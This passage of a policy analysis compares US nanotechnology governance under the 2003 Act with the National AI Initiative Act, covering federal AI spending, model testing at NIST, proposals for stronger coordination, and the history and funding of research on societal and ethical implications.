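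As of 22 July 2026, the committee's official web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings, and the names of members were available only by email request. The administration had by then ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026), but NIST was still inviting nominations for this one, so it seems to be dormant rather than abolished. Its apparent dormancy matters more for AI than it would for nanotechnology, because the AI Initiative Act has no separate National Academies review of the whole initiative.

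### What the annual reports reveal

Annual reports are a fairly easy test of coordination because the law sets a deadline and anyone can check whether it was met. The AI report on the President's budget request of 2 May 2025 was due within 90 days, by 31 July. It appeared in May 2026, at least nine months late and in the eighth month of the fiscal year it covers. Like the NNI's report on the same request, it came too late for Congress to use.

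The AI report is part of the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report on NITRD. Combining the two reports gives readers much more detail than the AI Initiative Act requires, because NITRD divides spending by agency and by program component area. But the report contains little on results. It refers readers to NSF's website for progress on the national AI research institutes, one of the Act's main creations.

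The 2026 request includes $2.8 billion for AI, but only $1.834 billion of that is in the category called "Artificial Intelligence." Agencies report the rest under other headings, such as robotics, cybersecurity or data management.

| Federal AI research ($ million) | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
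| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

(The near match between the 2025 figure of 1,833.9 and the 2026 figure of 1,834.0 is a coincidence.)

The second row is less certain. NIH accounts for more than half of it in the 2026 request. In large-scale data management, NIH counts $323.2 million of its $802.3 million as AI, or 40.3%, the same share as in 2024 and 2025. Its share for computing infrastructure is 24.3% in all three years. NIH probably applies a fixed percentage to each category instead of counting its AI projects every year. If so, a real shift towards AI within those categories would not show up in the total.

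The request is about 33% below the 2025 estimate. The Council gives two reasons for the reductions across NITRD: agencies are looking for savings, and actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed what the President requests. In nanotechnology, for example, Roco reports that NSF planned to spend about $425 million in 2021 but spent about $620 million. Actual spending on AI research may therefore fall by less than 33%.

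The priority for AI that the Council describes is harder to see in the spending figures. Total AI research is 36% of NITRD spending in both the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request, so AI would shrink at the same rate as everything else, although the share for the AI category alone rises from 20% to 23%. Later decisions could also change these shares. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme on AI for science, but it is unclear how much of that would count as research spending in these tables.

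### Companies pay for frontier AI

The biggest difference between the two fields is who pays for the research. Roco puts all US spending on nanotechnology research in 2008, public and private, at about $3.7 billion. The federal crosscut that year was at least $1.5 billion, so the NNI agencies paid for about two fifths of the country's research. Private spending had overtaken public spending in 2006, but federal grants were still large enough to influence the field's direction.

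The most capable AI models depend mainly on private money. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. The $2.8 billion federal request is about 0.4% of that total.

Capital spending buys data centres, chips and other equipment, while federal research money pays largely for scientists, students and experiments. Much of the equipment serves customers, and some of the capital spending is unrelated to AI. Comparing federal research money with the companies' AI research budgets would be fairer and probably show a smaller gap. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, federal agencies could not direct the development of frontier models by coordinating their grants better.

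The best reply is that the government can be useful without matching the companies' spending. Customers and the public have reason to want someone other than the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates American and foreign models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's whole AI research request for 2026 is only about $54 million, almost the same as in 2025.

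Public money can also support research that companies might neglect. According to the House Science Committee, NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to a project to build open AI models for science. An NSF pilot programme gives researchers access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

But testing depends on access and staff, and neither is secure. The centre works with companies through voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to take part. Chris Fall became the centre's director in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director to run it as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

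### Proposals for a stronger structure

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, proposed a more powerful arrangement in its *Final Report* of March 2021. A White House Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President, would set a national technology strategy and settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific goals. A National Technology Foundation, separate from NSF and with its own budget, would fund work between basic research and finished products.

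The council would have more authority over agencies than the NNI's subcommittee has, and the foundation could fill gaps without persuading another agency to pay. The commission also wanted non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The 2026 request is less than a tenth of that, even including defence research.

Congress adopted a milder version of the foundation in 2022, when it authorized a technology directorate inside NSF. The Super Intelligence Force has the direct access to the President that the commission wanted for its council. But it depends on the current President's support, and its announced role is to advise rather than to settle disputes over agencies' budgets.

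More recent proposals focus on testing. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the House Science Committee approved in 2024, would have authorized a centre to evaluate AI systems, but that Congress ended without enacting it. The committee held its January 2026 hearing partly to prepare for reauthorizing the AI Initiative Act, and bills introduced in 2026 would amend it to establish a federal centre for AI standards and testing.

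A centre established by law would be harder for a Commerce Secretary to reorganize. The Biden administration set up the existing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its duties in June 2025. However, a law would not by itself fund the centre or require companies to hand over their models. Congress would also have to decide whether the centre should expire with the rest of the initiative in 2031 or have a permanent place in NIST's own statute.

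## What became of the duty to consider effects on society?

The duty is still law, but federal agencies now meet it mostly by studying whether nanomaterials harm health or the environment. For about ten years, NSF also funded two large centres that studied the ethics, politics and public understanding of nanotechnology. The centres developed some promising methods, but there is little evidence that their findings changed what the NNI funded. The AI Initiative Act imposes a similar duty with fewer requirements. Unlike the 2003 Act, it does not list AI that surpasses human abilities among its concerns.

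### What the 2003 Act requires

The U.S. Congress put the societal mandate tenth in a list of eleven programme activities (§2(b)(10)). It covers ethical, legal, environmental and "other appropriate societal concerns", and it has four parts:

- The programme must set up research to identify these concerns and spread the results widely.
- The interdisciplinary research centres that it funds must include work on them.
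- Agencies must integrate this research with laboratory research "insofar as possible".
- The coordination office must arrange regular public discussions, for example citizens' panels.

The research programme had a precedent in the Human Genome Project, which had funded research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) since 1990. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, ELSI research was part of the thinking about nanotechnology even before the NNI began, partly because the genome programme seemed to have prevented public worries.

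Integrating societal research with laboratory work was a more ambitious aim. In its report on the House version of the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science said that societal research should influence the direction of both laboratory research and commercial products. The committee expected each annual report to show how societal research had affected the programme's goals.

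The Act supports the mandate with a separate spending figure each year and an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center" to study likely problems and recommend ways to prevent them (§9(a)). The interagency committee must also consider suggestions from the public discussions. But the Act sets no minimum for spending and gives nobody the power to delay a project over a societal concern, so an agency can consider a concern and still proceed as before.

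### How superhuman AI got into a nanotechnology law

The programme must consider, among other concerns, the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The idea goes back at least to a House Committee on Science hearing on 9 April 2003, transcribed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The briefing for members cited a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared intelligent, self-copying robots too small to see, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, which has the same theme.

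Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written two books on intelligent machines, testified first. He calculated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension every decade, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He expected that by then computers would exceed the human brain's computing capacity and scientists would be finishing reverse engineering the brain. He opposed giving up the research, arguing that this would drive it underground. He also compared self-replicating nanomachines to computer viruses, which defenders had kept to "a nuisance level" in an unregulated industry. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, objected that viruses stay inside computer systems, while nanomaterials would enter people's bodies and the biosphere.

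Representative Brad Sherman of California then asked each witness how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised them to pick a number so large that nobody would hold them to it. Kurzweil answered 26 years, which would be 2029. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, answered 25 to 30. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, answered 45, and Winner hoped it would never happen.

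Three weeks later, when the committee voted on the bill, Sherman proposed adding "nonhuman intelligence" to the list of concerns, and members agreed by voice vote. He argued that nanotechnology "is every bit as explosive as nuclear technology", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). The version the Senate passed that November already had the final wording about exceeding human capacity.

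The Act mentions AI once more, in §5(c). Another of Sherman's amendments led to this section's one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for responsible development. The study's six listed subjects include self-replicating machines, encryption, the enhancement of human intelligence, and "the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence". The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* for its first review under the Act repeats the whole list.

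Both clauses cover AI only as a possible result of nanotechnology. That possibility has partly come true, since AI runs on chips with nanoscale features. But the National Science and Technology Council's 2026 supplement presents AI as a priority that nanotechnology should advance, and its chapter on responsible development mentions AI only as a tool for analysing safety data. Sherman's concern remains in the statute but has had little visible effect on the programme.

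### Two amendments that failed

The committee also rejected two amendments that would have strengthened the mandate. Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas wanted to reserve at least 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications, an idea Colvin had supported at the hearing. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who later introduced the House bill behind the AI Initiative Act, wanted to require panels of citizens without scientific training. The final law mentions citizens' panels only as an example of what the coordination office might arrange "as appropriate".

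The argument for a fixed share was practical, since simply inviting research on societal implications might not produce any. In 2001 NSF had invited such proposals, received few and funded none. The National Academy of Sciences, quoted in the hearing's briefing, found several reasons. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same money, societal study was one of six optional extras in a proposal, and NSF's review panels included no social scientists. NSF had begun to correct this by 2003.

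Opponents worried about bureaucracy. Dana Rohrabacher of California told the witnesses that social scientists might become a filter between laboratories and the public, and that formal panels would give a platform to the technology's most extreme critics. Kurzweil shared his dislike of regulation but thought open debate, even if some of it was poorly informed, was better than a collapse of support like the one genetically modified food suffered in Europe.

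### Centres, citizens and laboratories

NSF's largest response was to fund two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They ran from 2005 to 2015 and cost over $23 million, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). That is roughly $2.3 million a year. Sherman's 5% would have been about $39 million a year under the House bill, which authorized $2.36 billion over three years, but it would also have covered environmental research.

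The Arizona centre polled the public and leading nanotechnology researchers, analysed publications and patents, and wrote future scenarios for people to discuss. It also organized the most ambitious attempt at public input, the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. The forum considered the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, which is close to one of the concerns named in the Act. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) reported on it, with NSF support, in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*.

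The forum adapted the Danish consensus conference. Eighty-six people with no background in nanotechnology formed six panels in different parts of the country. Over about a month, they studied briefing material, met in person, and questioned scientists in nine two-hour online sessions, according to the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*. Each panel then tried to agree on recommendations and wrote its own report on safety, health, the environment, economic effects, and how to govern the technology.

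Participants became more concerned as they learned more, according to North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. This is awkward for anyone who sees public engagement as a way to win acceptance. Still, 86 people cannot represent the whole public, and concern about human enhancement may not extend to nanotechnology in sunscreen or computer chips. The forum showed that ordinary people could discuss a difficult technology in an organized way. But a university centre ran it rather than the coordination office, and the Act asked officials only to consider suggestions from such discussions.

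Erik Fisher, working with the engineer Roop Mahajan, tested the integration requirement by talking regularly with researchers in an academic nanotechnology laboratory about the decisions they were making. He wanted to make the researchers more aware that they could choose differently, not to change their decisions. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham call this approach "midstream modulation" because it takes place during the research, after officials have funded the work and before anyone sells a product.

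The conversations did not hamper the research, and one researcher changed several decisions as a result, according to *Nanotechnology and Society*, the project's web page. This is some evidence against Rohrabacher's fear that social research would obstruct laboratories, but the study was very small and the researchers had agreed to take part. The person who embedded himself in the laboratory to encourage reflection was also not a neutral judge of whether it worked.

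Some funding for this kind of work continued after 2015. The University of Texas at Austin's *Social & Ethical Implications of Nano* describes a smaller programme that ran from 2015 to 2025 within NSF's national network of nanotechnology laboratories. From 2016, everyone who wanted to use the university's nanofabrication facility had to complete a module on ethical leadership as part of their training. The module probably reached more working scientists than Fisher's conversations did, but it was much less demanding than regular discussion of a researcher's own project.

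In January 2021 a participant in an NNI planning workshop complained that ELSI research had gone "unfunded for at least a decade", according to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group (IATP, 2021). The two centres and the Texas programme show that the complaint was exaggerated. But IATP also reported that the proposed 2021 budget had no money for ELSI research, and that the organizers' questions about responsible development covered only environmental, health and safety (EHS) research.

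EHS research has lasted better, partly because several agencies need the results for their own work. The interagency working group on environmental and health implications still meets. Its members share safety data in compatible formats, and seven groups of American and European scientists work together on specific research problems. Agencies now use methods developed for manufactured nanomaterials to study tiny plastic particles in human tissue, fumes from 3D printers and wildfire smoke. But IATP pointed out in 2021 that the NNI had not published a new EHS strategy since 2011.

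### How much money went to responsible development

Agencies reported $53.9 million for responsible development in 2024, or 2.4% of the crosscut. The 2026 request would cut the category by 68% from the 2025 estimate, about twice the percentage cut to the NNI as a whole.

| Responsible development ($ million) | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 19.1 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
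| National Science Foundation | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Other agencies | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| Share of the crosscut | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

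(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, would no longer appear in the table, although actual spending may again exceed the request.

These totals cover more than ELSI research. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions*, the category includes EHS research, research on broader social effects, and work on research integrity and reproducibility. Public engagement is part of the societal mandate but falls under the education category. The tables give neither a figure for ELSI research nor a total that matches the mandate, although the Act calls for a separate spending figure for "all activities" under it. ELSI research probably accounts for a small part of the $53.9 million, because nearly all of the supplement's examples concern toxicity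 and exposure. One exception is a project on what people with an interest in food and farming thought of nanotechnology in food.

Colvin had warned the committee of the opposite problem in 2003, that agencies would interpret "societal impact" as social science and neglect environmental research unless the law mentioned it. Congress did include it in the law, and environmental and health research now dominates.

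Even the narrower EHS label has been unreliable. In 2008 GAO examined 119 projects that agencies had reported as EHS research for fiscal year 2006 and found that 22 were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these explored using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards, which does not show whether a nanomaterial is safe. EHS totals can also be too low. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, counts some work that supports responsible development under other categories.

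### Did early attention make a difference?

Critics and defenders of the mandate partly disagree about its purpose. In *Contradictory intent*, Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argued that Congress wanted to get technology into use quickly and to develop it with more regard for society, but did not reconcile these aims. Under the Act, the programme is to speed up "deployment and application" (§2(b)(7)) and, three items later, to consider societal concerns during development. The Act does not establish which aim should prevail if social research finds a good reason to slow down. Fisher and Mahajan also thought that the integration requirement could mark a radical shift in policy if agencies carried it out.

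In practice, speed seems to have taken priority over considering effects on society. The 2026 supplement justifies responsible development on the grounds that it builds public confidence and gives companies regulatory certainty, which gets discoveries to market sooner. Its chapter on responsible development lists many studies but gives no example of societal research changing the NNI's goals, although the House committee had expected to read about such changes every year.

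Some critics thought that ethics had never had much influence. David Rejeski, who directed a policy group called the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, complained in its *Ethical Evaluations of Nanotechnology* that organizers left ethics to the end of scientific conferences or handed it to social scientists. Issues in Science and Technology's *Tiny Technology, Enormous Implications* acknowledges that the NNI had made some effort to identify social and ethical issues beyond safety, but notes that its core documents didn't specify what they were. It is hard to make an agency responsible for such issues when nobody has specified them.

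Defenders of the mandate have a good case on safety. Twenty years of support gave agencies instruments, databases and trained people that they could quickly apply to plastic particles. The case on public trust is weaker. Maynard (2008), a specialist in nanotechnology risk, drew on earlier conflicts over technology to argue that developers should involve interested parties as early as possible. Nanotechnology later avoided a backlash on the scale of the one against genetically modified food, but the mandate may not be the reason. Many nanotechnology products are components that buyers never notice, and no comparable country developed the same products without any attention to society, so there is no case to compare against.

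### The AI law's version

The AI Initiative Act requires the interagency committee's strategic plan to support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias issues. This list suits AI better than the nanotechnology list would. Congress also told NSF to report on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement in some or all grant applications (§5401), but it did not require the statements themselves. Requiring them in all applications could have brought societal questions into every funded project.

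The AI law is weaker on accountability and public input. It does not require a separate figure for spending on societal work, so there is no official AI equivalent of nanotechnology's 2.4%. It also leaves out the citizens' panels. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received more than 10,000, whereas the nanotechnology forum had 86 participants. But an open invitation attracts people who already have strong views or a financial interest, and it gives them no chance to question experts or hear from one another.

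Agencies have done substantial work on the subjects the Act lists. In January 2023 NIST published the risk management framework that Congress had asked for. In May the government updated its research plan, with ethical, legal and societal implications as one of nine strategies. That month NSF also announced a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland. The institute costs nearly as much as the two nanotechnology centres combined. Some of this might have happened without the Act, since earlier editions of the research plan already had a strategy on societal implications.

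In "Navigating Advanced Technology Transitions", a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University compare fears that AI could threaten humanity's survival to fears of runaway nanomachines. They say the nanotechnology community learned to involve social scientists, campaigners and other outsiders, while AI developers were relying on a much narrower group. They argue that relying on such a narrow group could endanger AI's long-term success.

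The nanotechnology record supports part of this argument. Involving outsiders was feasible, cost little and did not noticeably slow research. It is less clear that their involvement changed the technology, so copying the meetings and centres might not be enough. Maynard is also partly judging a field in which he spent much of his career.

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office reports that scholars have applied lessons from the NNI to synthetic biology and, most recently, AI. The office held a workshop in July 2024 to bring social scientists back into nanotechnology. Participants suggested putting social scientists on grant review panels and treating values such as privacy and fair access as design constraints, as engineers already treat cost and safety.

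Both suggestions could work for AI research at universities, where a funding agency can attach conditions to its grants. They would have much less effect on the most advanced models, because the companies that build them rely mainly on private money.
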